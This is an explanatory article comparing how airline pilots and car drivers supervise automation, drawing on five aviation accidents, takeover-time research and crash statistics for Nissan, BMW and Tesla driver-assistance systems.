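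Crews detected and acted on 52% of these errors before they led to another error or an undesired aircraft state, such as flying at the wrong speed or away from the intended path. Another 37% led to one of these outcomes. Nobody corrected the remaining 11% in time, but they apparently did no harm.

The 52% catch probability is a much stricter measure than the one that matters for accidents, because it counts trivial errors as well as dangerous ones, and a crew that lets an aircraft stray from its path can still correct it long before a crash. The figure is also imperfect, since observers cannot see every error and pilots may be more careful with a stranger in the cockpit.

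Crews make automation errors mostly when they are busy. Descent, approach and landing accounted for 47% of these errors and cruise for only 8%, although cruise is often the longest part of a flight. Crews can make an error each time the plan changes, and only one flight in ten went exactly as first entered in the flight management system.

The observed flights also help explain why the Turkish and Asiana crews continued approaches they should have abandoned. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, too high or at the wrong thrust as it nears the runway. On the observed flights, crews continued 97% of unstable approaches to a landing. Most of these landings were normal, and the rest were safe but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway.

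Pilots therefore learn from experience that continuing usually works. Abandoning the landing is also demanding. Crews that did so after an unstable approach exceeded some limit, such as a maximum speed for the flaps, 98% of the time. These figures show why a rule that looks obvious in an accident report can be hard to follow, but they do not justify continuing, because a rare crash can outweigh many uneventful landings.

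### Common causes and different remedies

| Flight | Information the automation used | Warning to the crew | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Three airspeed measurements that became unreliable together | Immediate, but confusing | Less than a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope |
| Turkish 1951 | One of two radio altimeters | Stall warning just below 500 feet | Roughly one and a half to two minutes before that warning |
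| Asiana 214 | No faulty sensor | A mode display, with no alarm until the last seconds | A little over a minute |
| Lion Air 610 | One angle-of-attack sensor | Several alerts, none of which identified MCAS | Less than 12 minutes |
| Qantas 72 | Three angle-of-attack values, one with false bursts | Many alerts, mostly spurious | Two minutes after the first alerts, but almost none once the dive began |

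The autopilot did not malfunction in any of these cases. It disconnected on Air France 447 because the speeds were unreliable, and on Turkish 1951 it followed the radio beam correctly. It was off when Asiana 214, Lion Air 610 and Qantas 72 got into serious trouble. The danger came from other automation, bad data, or the way several systems and the crew worked together. Counting autopilot failures would therefore miss most of the risk of an automated cockpit.

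In four of the five cases, a similar fault had occurred on an earlier flight that ended safely. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise, the Turkish aircraft had a history of altimeter trouble, and the Lion Air aircraft had nearly the same problem on its previous flight. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had produced similar false data on the same aircraft in 2006, without disrupting the flight. Safe landings made it easier to underestimate these faults. An organisation that relies on human supervisors needs to investigate faults even when nobody gets hurt.

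The cases call for different technical remedies. MCAS could have detected doubtful data by checking a second angle-of-attack sensor, and the autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines flight could have done so by comparing the two radio altimeters. More airspeed probes of the same kind would have helped Air France 447 much less, because ice could block them all. Qantas 72 already had three data sources and needed better software to compare them. On Asiana 214 the sensors worked, but the crew needed a clearer sign that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed.

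More time would not have solved every problem either. The Turkish and Asiana pilots could probably have recovered easily if something had drawn their attention to the speed half a minute earlier. The Air France pilots knew at once that something was wrong, but they needed more than a warning to know what to do. A pilot who takes over suddenly must also be able to diagnose the situation and fly the aircraft. Hand-flying errors occurred in more than 60% of the PARC/CAST group's 26 accidents, often together with difficulty in taking over from automation.

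## What pilots have that drivers usually lack

Most of the crews in these accidents failed even though they were trained professionals with a colleague beside them. Drivers often have neither advantage, and they usually have much less time to respond.

### Seconds and minutes

At 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 metres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side. If the automation turns it 2 degrees off course, it moves sideways at 31.3 × sin(2°) = 1.09 metres a second and starts to leave the lane after 0.87 seconds. The driver has to notice the error and correct the steering in that time.

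A driver has slightly longer if the automation fails to react to something ahead. At 31.3 metres per second, the car reaches a stationary vehicle 150 metres away in 4.8 seconds. If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 31.3² / (2 × 7) = 70 metres to stop. The driver must therefore start braking within the first 80 metres, which the car covers in 2.6 seconds.

An airliner at 450 knots flies more than seven times as fast as the car but has far more room.

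| Situation | What happens if nobody acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 70 mph turns 2 degrees off course | Starts to leave its lane | 0.9 seconds |
| Car at 70 mph, stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead | Hits the vehicle | 4.8 seconds |
| Airliner at 450 knots turns 2 degrees off course | Strays one nautical mile from its route | 3.8 minutes |
| Airliner at 35,000 feet starts to descend at 3,000 feet a minute | Reaches sea level | 11.7 minutes |
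| Airliner on a normal approach at 140 knots, 200 feet above the runway | Reaches the ground | 16 seconds |

Casner told Scientific American that pilots can use those minutes to consult emergency checklists and get help from the rest of the crew. Pilots also work in more orderly surroundings than drivers do. Controllers keep aircraft apart and charts show the high ground, whereas a driver may come upon a cyclist or fallen cargo with almost no warning.

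However, a pilot in cruise doesn't always have minutes to respond. Air France 447 left its flight envelope in less than a minute. An aircraft descending at 3,000 feet a minute reaches the altitude of traffic 1,000 feet below it in 20 seconds.

Drivers usually have to react faster than pilots, except near the ground, where pilots may have as little time. But the right reaction is often simpler for a driver, who can stop the car. Hard braking brings a car from 70 mph to rest in about four and a half seconds, although a stationary car on a motorway is in danger. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so the crew of Qantas 72 spent about 50 minutes in an aircraft that they thought might dive again.

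### How quickly drivers take over

Most experiments on handovers use systems that ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average across studies is 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a system designed around the average driver gives the slowest ones too little time. Giving everyone a very long warning doesn't solve the problem, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

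In the example of the stationary vehicle, a driver who starts to brake after 2.72 seconds has already covered 85 metres and hits the vehicle at about 19 mph. This estimate is only a rough guide to Level 2, because the experiments mostly concern Level 3. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, which saves time. But Koopman points out that a Level 2 system does not have to warn the driver of a problem.

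Even when a warning comes, it may be too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering systems could not handle. In these tests, one car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came an average of 0.47 seconds before.

Researchers call a failure without a request to take over a silent failure. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises several experiments on silent failures. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly when lane keeping failed silently, and strayed out of their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving by hand.

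Evidence from real roads is more encouraging about drivers' alertness. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They studied the 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases, so most of these responses were not just reactions to the system switching off.

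Taking over did not immediately end the danger. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. For these cases, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after they took over. Some delay is unavoidable, because a car takes time to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead.

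These recordings cannot show the catch probability because they include only times when a driver took over. They also come from cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose users may know more about automation than most drivers.

### Drivers who see the hazard and still crash

A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for 30 minutes. A hidden person simulated the automation, which seemed highly reliable. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not detect.

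Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object, even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road and they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to deal with the object. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers who highly trusted the automation responded later, and that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference. In a related test, a more advanced system asked drivers to take over before the same event, and none of them crashed.

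The 28% is not an estimate for real roads. People on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag was not worth braking for. But the result separates seeing a hazard from realising in time that the automation will not respond, and a supervising driver has to do both. The crew of Turkish 1951 may similarly have failed to realise in time that the automation would not correct the low thrust.

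Keeping the driver steering may reduce the problem. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people in a driving simulator in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. In the other, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. In every automated trial, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and, without warning the driver, steered towards a collision.

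Drivers who shared the steering reacted faster and kept a longer time to collision. George and colleagues call their results preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The researchers had also warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight automated trials, so nobody had hours of good performance to make them complacent. The researchers defined the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, which may explain part of the difference in reaction time.

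The researchers also found that slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, the opposite of what they had predicted. If that holds more widely, drivers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they supervise.

### Training and practice

Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft they fly and take regular tests, whereas a driver usually passes one test, perhaps decades before buying a car with automation. US airlines must also train pilots to fly by hand in specific emergencies, including stalls and the loss of reliable airspeed readings that confused the crew of Air France 447. In 2013 the FAA adopted the rule that added much of this training, but it gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

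Airlines have often trained pilots better for flying than for monitoring. In a 2016 audit, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that only five of the 19 simulator training plans it reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it beyond listening for callouts. One pilot who examined others for the FAA said most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during tests, to reduce the chance of an error. The auditors asked the FAA to define ways to measure monitoring skill. The agency declined to base training on such measures but agreed to write guidance on monitoring duties.

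The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines teach and check how pilots monitor the flight path, manage their attention and decide when to intervene. It also encourages pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights, if the weather, traffic and their workload allow. It advises against quotas for manual flying hours unless scientific evidence supports them.

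EASA is more cautious. In its 2025 bulletin, it encourages practice but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly by hand on commercial flights, and to use flight data to check whether the practice makes flying less precise. Neither agency's guidance is legally binding.

A 2025 survey of 23 airlines suggests that many pilots still get too little practice at flying by hand. Sunjoo Advani, whose company ran the survey, questioned training managers and chief pilots. Halldale reports that 30% admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents commented that many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on ordinary flights. Some pilots avoid it because they fear that small deviations will show up in flight data monitoring, and less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. The survey was small and measured managers' opinions rather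 than pilots' skill. But Advani described a senior examiner who had a "tough time" flying straight and level without the usual computer assistance.

Drivers probably get more practice at taking over than pilots do. Wang and Zhou collected data from 2,585 drives, which averaged more than six takeovers each. Many drivers also steer by hand on local roads. But most of the takeovers were probably routine, such as turning at a junction, and routine takeovers don't prepare a driver for a sudden swerve.

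### A second person and agreed procedures

In an airliner, one pilot is responsible for the flight path, whether flying by hand or using the autopilot, and the other checks it. The pilot who checks used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to the ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, the FAA emphasised the name "pilot monitoring" in 2003 because it made more sense to name the role after what the pilot was doing.

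The FAA recommends that the monitoring pilot intervene in steps. The monitoring pilot first points out a deviation, for example by saying "one dot high" when the aircraft is slightly above its path to the runway. If the deviation continues, the monitoring pilot suggests a correction. In one example, the pilot flying does not respond to two challenges in a row, so the monitoring pilot says "I have control, going around" and abandons the landing. Pilots sometimes notice an error and stay silent, and this procedure sets out when they should speak up and when they should take over.

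A driver has no equivalent of a second pilot. A passenger may shout a warning but has no duty to watch the road and no brake pedal. Even so, two pilots can miss the same error.

Airline procedures also help pilots catch errors before they affect the flight. The FAA recommends quickly checking whether the automation's inputs and outputs look plausible, and asks crews to plan their workload around the moments when a deviation is most likely. A driver could do something similar, such as taking over before roadworks, but nobody checks whether they do. Many don't know the basic rules for their own car. In a survey of owners, many whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could take them off for long periods.

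### Sensors in place of a colleague

Carmakers try to replace some of this discipline with driver monitoring. Some cars check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, while others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car warns them and may eventually slow down or switch off the automation.

Streetsblog California's *How Automakers Can Stop Humans From Over Relying on Automated Safety Tech* (2022) describes a safety rating planned by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers. To earn the top rating, a car must ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it.

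Tests of hand sensing give mixed results. In a simulator experiment, 91 people drove or supervised automation while doing a distracting visual task. Those supervising automation more often failed to respond to hazards than those driving without it. Keeping a hand on the wheel improved responses compared with driving hands-free. Pipkorn and colleagues found no such benefit, perhaps because their drivers were already looking at the road. Holding the wheel may help a distracted driver recover, but it does not correct an attentive driver's belief that the car will brake.

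The sensors and warnings can also fail. In tests of a Tesla Model 3 published by the US government, the computer vision systems performed very unevenly, even on the same car. The researchers thought this probably caused some of the delays in alerting drivers who had taken their hands off the wheel. The Auto Wire (2026) reports that the NTSB investigated two fatal crashes of Ford cars in which distracted drivers were looking away from the road and the monitoring systems did not intervene soon enough. Ford said its system had no defects.

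Cameras can detect a driver who looks at a phone for several seconds, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of supervision. However, they measure where the driver is looking, not what the driver understands. A monitoring pilot can ask the other pilot a question and take over if no answer comes. Most cars can only repeat a warning or slow down, and their manufacturer is responsible for both the system that drives and the system that judges the driver.

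### Fitness for duty and older drivers

Airline pilots must pass regular medical examinations, and regulators limit their working hours. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/002/R* (2025), for example, covers changes to European rules on pilots' medical fitness, relief pilots and testing. Drivers face much looser checks and may set out tired after a full day's work, with no dispatcher to find a replacement.

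Drivers' fitness to supervise automation became part of a dispute over Tesla's marketing in November 2026. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD (Supervised) for errands and family visits. Tesla has told older people that the system can "give you back your freedom", and Musk has said it makes travel safer for them. Tesla's instructions still require an attentive driver. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, argues that the people who would benefit most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it.

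The argument made by White and the other lawyer Osmonbekov quotes deserves an answer, even though both may profit from suing carmakers. Poor eyesight or slow reactions can make a person worse both at driving by hand and at catching the automation's errors. Whether automation helps that person depends on which effect is larger.

Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. Automation could help if it handled signals reliably, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating reports that cars using FSD ran red lights, including six reports of crashes. Older drivers may find the system's errors at traffic lights the hardest to catch.

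The evidence does not justify treating everyone over a certain age as an unfit supervisor. Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers took longer to take over and another that found no significant difference. The Iowa study helps little because it covers crashes in general, not how well older people supervise automation. A fair comparison also depends on what the person would do without the system. Someone who would otherwise drive by hand might be safer with it, while someone who would otherwise have stopped driving takes on a new risk in return for independence. Neither Tesla's videos nor the lawyers' objections show how often older drivers catch the system's errors.

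### Learning from errors that someone caught

The FAA recommends that airlines learn from flights that end safely, using voluntary crew reports, routine analysis of flight data and trained observers in the cockpit to improve procedures and training. These programmes can reveal a problem before it causes an accident, though the accidents described earlier show that organisations do not always act on the warning. The programmes also depend on pilots' trust, as the fear of flight data monitoring in Advani's survey shows.

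US rules for cars concentrate on crashes. Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that since June 2021 NHTSA has required certain manufacturers and operators to report some crashes involving Level 2 systems. A driver who corrects a dangerous swerve does not have to report it. The manufacturer may learn of it from the car's data, but other manufacturers and outside researchers usually will not. Crash records are also incomplete. According to The Auto Wire, no federal rule requires carmakers to record detailed data when these systems are active in a crash.

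### Could drivers learn to supervise?

Casner and Hutchins, two of the researchers who compared cockpits with cars in 2016, want carmakers to follow the airlines' example. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Autopilot Training Can Teach Carmakers and Drivers* summarises their 2019 proposal. The two researchers argue that drivers need to understand what the buttons do, but also how the automation works and how it changes their own behaviour. They suggest reviving high school driver education in the US, which has declined over several decades.

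Drivers have a lot to learn about driver-assistance systems. The Association for Psychological Science cites a 2018 European survey in which 11% of drivers thought they could nap, read a newspaper or watch a film while a highway driving system was on. Casner and Hutchins found that owners' manuals list important limitations of these systems. For example, some collision warnings may miss pedestrians below a certain height, and adaptive cruise control may start following a car in another lane when the road bends. Casner and Hutchins credit better training with helping to reduce airline crashes, but airlines made many other improvements in the same years.

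In *Certified to Drive*, Mukherjee, Parekh and Tayal (2025) go further by proposing short official lessons on Level 2 systems, followed by compulsory training and a certificate that drivers would renew every few years or after a major software update. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and hard to enforce, that some drivers would resist it, and that people in rural areas might struggle to attend. They support the proposal mainly by comparing it with other kinds of training, and cite no trial in which trained Level 2 drivers had fewer crashes.

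The content of the training would matter. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study in which demonstration drives increased people's knowledge of driver-assistance systems and their trust in them. More trust could be harmful, because the drivers on the test track who trusted the automation most responded later. Telling those drivers about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. Practising unexpected failures in a simulator or on a test track might work better, because drivers would experience the car failing to brake. Airlines already train pilots in a similar way, but they can spread the cost of a simulator over many crews and require everyone to attend.

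## What crash records show about supervised driving systems

Even if drivers supervise automation less reliably than pilots do, they may still crash less often with it than without it. Only crash records can show whether they do. The evidence is clear for automatic emergency braking, which backs up the driver, but much less certain for systems that steer continuously under the driver's supervision.

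### Automatic emergency braking

Researchers usually measure the effect of emergency braking by comparing cars of the same model with and without it. Mueller reviews the results for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Advanced driver assistance*. Systems that warn the driver and then brake cut rear-end crashes in half, while systems that only warn cut them by 27%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the braking, which works even if the driver does not respond.

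Emergency braking also makes the remaining crashes less severe. In a 2013 demonstration, IIHS drove a car into a stationary one at 25 mph, then repeated the test at 12 mph, the speed to which emergency braking would have slowed the car. The damage fell from about $28,000 to $5,700. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 12 mph has 23% of the energy it has at 25 mph.

The benefit is smaller for pedestrians. Systems that recognise them cut pedestrian crashes by 27%. Many of these systems work poorly in the dark, although newer ones do better.

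The evidence on emergency braking is strong partly because drivers leave the system on. Researchers checked more than 2,000 vehicles arriving at dealerships in 2023 and found it active in 93%. Comparing cars with and without the equipment is therefore almost the same as comparing driving with and without its help. That isn't true of partial driving automation, which the driver has to switch on.

### Nissan and BMW cars on fast and slow roads

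*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, tested whether partial driving automation prevents crashes that two simpler systems, emergency braking and lane departure prevention, do not. Lane departure prevention steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane. The study covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, some with BMW's Driving Assistant Plus.

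The crashes came from police records in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. Researchers estimated how far the cars had driven by calculating average daily mileage from pairs of odometer readings and multiplying it by the number of days that similar cars were insured. Cicchino compared crashes per mile, adjusting for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

She counted only crashes that the automation might plausibly prevent. These were crashes in which the study car rear-ended the car ahead or left its lane unintentionally. She looked first at limited-access roads such as interstates, which the systems were designed for, and then at roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use them. The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant simpler system. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

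| Cars and crash type | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% fewer (0% to 45% fewer) | 43% fewer (20% to 59% fewer) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 25% fewer (0% to 44% fewer) | 31% fewer (7% to 49% fewer) |
| BMW, lane departure | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

BMW's system showed no significant benefit. Cicchino left out BMW's rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had better emergency braking, and she could not have separated the two effects.

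Nissan cars with the automation had 26% fewer crashes on fast roads than those without it. If the automation prevented those crashes, the difference should have been largest on the roads where drivers used it. But the difference was larger on slow roads, where the system was mostly off. Below 37 mph, its lane centring worked only behind another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore have reduced crashes on slow roads, and it could also explain the difference on fast roads.

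Headlights are one possible explanation. IIHS (2024) explains that Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The cars with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane departure crashes on limited-access roads in the dark. But headlights should matter less for rear-end crashes, because the car ahead has tail lights. Careful drivers may also have been more likely to buy the system.

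If the unknown factor reduced rear-end crashes by 43% on every kind of road, the automation itself would have multiplied crashes on fast roads by 0.74 / 0.57 = 1.3, because the crash rate there was 0.74 times that of cars without the system. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from about 0.8 to 2. The data are therefore consistent with the automation preventing some crashes, having no effect, or causing some.

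The slow-road comparison also has a weakness, because odometers don't record the type of road. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist drove a larger share of their miles on interstates, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove less there. The study would then understate the system's benefit on fast roads.

### What the study could miss

Cicchino knew which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on at the time of a crash, which can hide a real benefit. In one trial of Volvo's system, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version. Suppose a system is on for 20% of those miles and halves the crash rate while it is on. The overall rate then falls by only 10%, to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 of what it was. A fall of that size easily fits BMW's result, so the study cannot rule out that a system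 works very well when drivers use it.

By the same arithmetic, if Nissan's drivers used their system as little as Volvo's drivers used theirs, it could not have reduced crashes by 26% even if it had prevented every crash while it was on.

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence of a safety benefit and that people should treat partial automation as a convenience. This is a sensible rule for regulators and buyers, because the burden of proof should fall on whoever claims the benefit. But the study doesn't show that the systems are useless. It covered few crashes, and Nissan and BMW have since replaced the early designs it examined.

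### Insurance claims and other studies

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, had already compared insurance claims for the same Nissans and BMWs, with similar results.

| Equipment | Nissan: claims for damage to others | BMW: claims for damage to others |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer | 13% fewer |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further reduction | 25% fewer |
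| The same, plus lane centring (partial automation) | No further reduction | No further reduction |

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead. It seems to explain why the drop among the BMWs was 25% rather than 13%, but the cars with the larger drop also had better emergency braking, so adaptive cruise control may not have contributed to the difference.

Even a large benefit from partial automation on motorways would hardly show in insurance claims, because many claims come from car parks and other low-speed driving, where the automation is off. Cicchino also cites a study of crashes on limited-access highways that found no meaningful difference between General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's partial automation. In another study, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise than when driving by hand in similar conditions, which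 is hopeful but doesn't show that they crashed less.

Even a driving system that worked perfectly on highways would have a limited effect. In 2021, only 6% of US police-reported crashes were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates. Mueller cites a calculation that if automation drove every interstate mile without a crash, US road deaths would fall by 17% and injuries by 9%. She thinks nobody yet knows whether partial automation improves safety.

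A system that also works on city streets could prevent many more crashes, but it could cause more too. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is such a system, and Tesla publishes far more data on it than IIHS had.

### Tesla's figures for the United States

Tesla's cars report crashes and mileage automatically, so the company knows whether its system was on. It calls a collision "major" if airbags or similar restraints deploy. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the February 2026 figures for cars without FSD, and Electrek gives a later figure for FSD.

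| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 |
| Teslas driven by hand, without active safety features | 855,000 |
| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Teslas with FSD (Supervised) engaged | 5.3 million |

A Tesla using FSD travels eight times as far between major collisions as the average US car, but most of that advantage comes from factors other than FSD. Older Teslas without active safety features travel 1.3 times as far as the average car. Manually driven Teslas with those features, which include emergency braking, travel 2.6 times as far as the older Teslas. Teslas using FSD travel 2.4 times as far as manually driven Teslas with the same features. The 2.6 figure doesn't measure the effect of emergency braking alone, because the cars with it are also newer, but it is at least as large as the figure for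 FSD.

The US average is a poor benchmark in other ways too. Tesla calculates it from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed, and counts every vehicle in those crashes, including some whose airbags never deployed. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected to this method and argued that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments instead (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

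Tesla replies that the federal database of tow-away crashes is the closest match of the three it considered. One of the others consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and the other covers only fatal crashes. The criticism is sometimes exaggerated. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* says Tesla compares its airbag crashes with all US crashes, including minor ones, but the method Tesla describes excludes crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed a tow.

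The average North American car is also more than 12 years old. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses Tesla's safety report as "marketing puffery". Tesla describes the comparison with its own manually driven cars as the most direct and valid one, and says that the US average only reinforces it. The comparison with Tesla's own cars is the one worth examining, although executives have preferred to cite larger numbers in public, such as "10x safer".

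### How road type can create an advantage

Cars crash less often per mile on highways, which have no junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. A system that drivers use mostly on highways will therefore look safe even if it prevents no crashes.

The effect can be large. In 2025, Teslas driven by hand had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.75 on other roads. A hypothetical system would leave both rates unchanged, but highways would account for 90% of the miles people drive with it and 40% of the miles they drive manually.

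Rate with the system: 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.26

Rate by hand: 0.4 × 0.21 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.53

The system appears to halve major collisions even though it prevents none. If it made driving 20% more dangerous on both kinds of road, its collision rate would be 0.32, and an advertisement could still truthfully say that its users had 40% fewer crashes per mile.

This problem affected Tesla's older statistics for Autopilot, which people used mainly on highways. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it. According to Cicchino, when transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for the share of driving on freeways, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

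Tesla has now published the breakdown by road type that critics wanted for FSD. *Article 39*, part of the evidence for Tesla's application in Europe, covers North America from January to October 2025. Arterials are main through roads, and collectors are the busier streets within towns.

| Road type | FSD: major collisions per million miles | By hand, with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
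| Highway | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% fewer |
| Arterial | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% fewer |
| Local street | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% fewer |

Cars using FSD had 382 major collisions, 49% fewer than the roughly 750 they would have had at the manual rate on each type of road. The difference is larger when all roads are combined, at 61% fewer per mile, because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Major collisions are less frequent per mile on highways.

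### What might explain the rest

Differences between the cars could still explain a gap of this size. Tesla counts FSD miles only in vehicles with its newer Hardware 4 computer, but describes no such limit for manual driving. The manually driven cars covered 25 billion miles in ten months. Tesla gives the same pace for manual driving by its whole US fleet, so this group must include many older cars.

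The difference could also come from when people use the system. A driver may use FSD on a quiet evening commute and take over in heavy snow or around roadworks. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. The comparison also does not look at the same drivers with and without FSD. People who like to drive fast may prefer to drive manually, and their crashes are then counted as manual-driving crashes.

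Tesla's figures may also miss some crashes. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD puts a car in a bad position and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. The senators add that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it.

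Tesla would need to have missed about 370 major collisions involving FSD, nearly as many as it counted, for these gaps to explain the whole difference. Some reports from manually driven cars would be lost too, since crashes can also destroy their equipment. Differences between the two groups in cars, drivers and conditions are a more serious objection, because nobody outside Tesla can estimate their effect.

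Tesla's best evidence against that objection is the change over time. From 2024 to 2025, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by about 40% on each type of non-highway road, while the rates for manual driving with active safety features fell by 10% or less. If FSD looked safe only because of who used it and when, its rate should not have fallen so much unless its users or their habits changed. They may have, because FSD's mileage grew about 4.5-fold. Only the fall on urban collector roads was statistically significant. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

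The company also reports that emergency braking activated 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD than when people drove manually. This suggests fewer near misses, but the count excludes any in which both systems failed to detect the obstacle.

Tesla knows when its system was on, but it has a commercial interest in the result and has not shown what happens where FSD should make no difference. Cicchino, in the IIHS study, had no record of when drivers used the system, but she checked her result on roads where it was mostly off, and that check overturned the obvious conclusion. A convincing study would have both usage records and such a check, for example by following the same owners on the same roads before and after they got FSD.

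### A result that car and driver share

If FSD, as people use it, does halve major collisions, that is a large benefit and a good example of successful supervision, but the reduction is due to both the car and the driver.

In its European application, Tesla credits FSD's low collision rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary and to the monitoring that keeps them attentive. It argues that judging FSD only by how it executes manoeuvres would misrepresent it. It is fair to judge a supervised system together with its driver and monitoring, but Tesla then cannot also credit the same record to the software alone.

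The same crash rate is consistent with software of very different reliability, depending on how many of its errors drivers correct. FSD had 0.2 major collisions per million miles, or one every 5 million miles. If all of them came from software errors that drivers failed to correct, and drivers catch 90% of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision, the software would cause one every 500,000 miles on its own. If drivers catch 99%, it would cause one every 50,000 miles.

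### Federal reports and investigations

NHTSA's crash reports on Level 2 systems can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because carmakers don't have to report how many miles were driven with the systems on. Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked the agency to make carmakers report mileage, road type and the data behind their public claims about safety. They also asked whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's figures, and why it lets the company withhold details of its crashes as confidential business information. They asked for answers by 6 July 2026.

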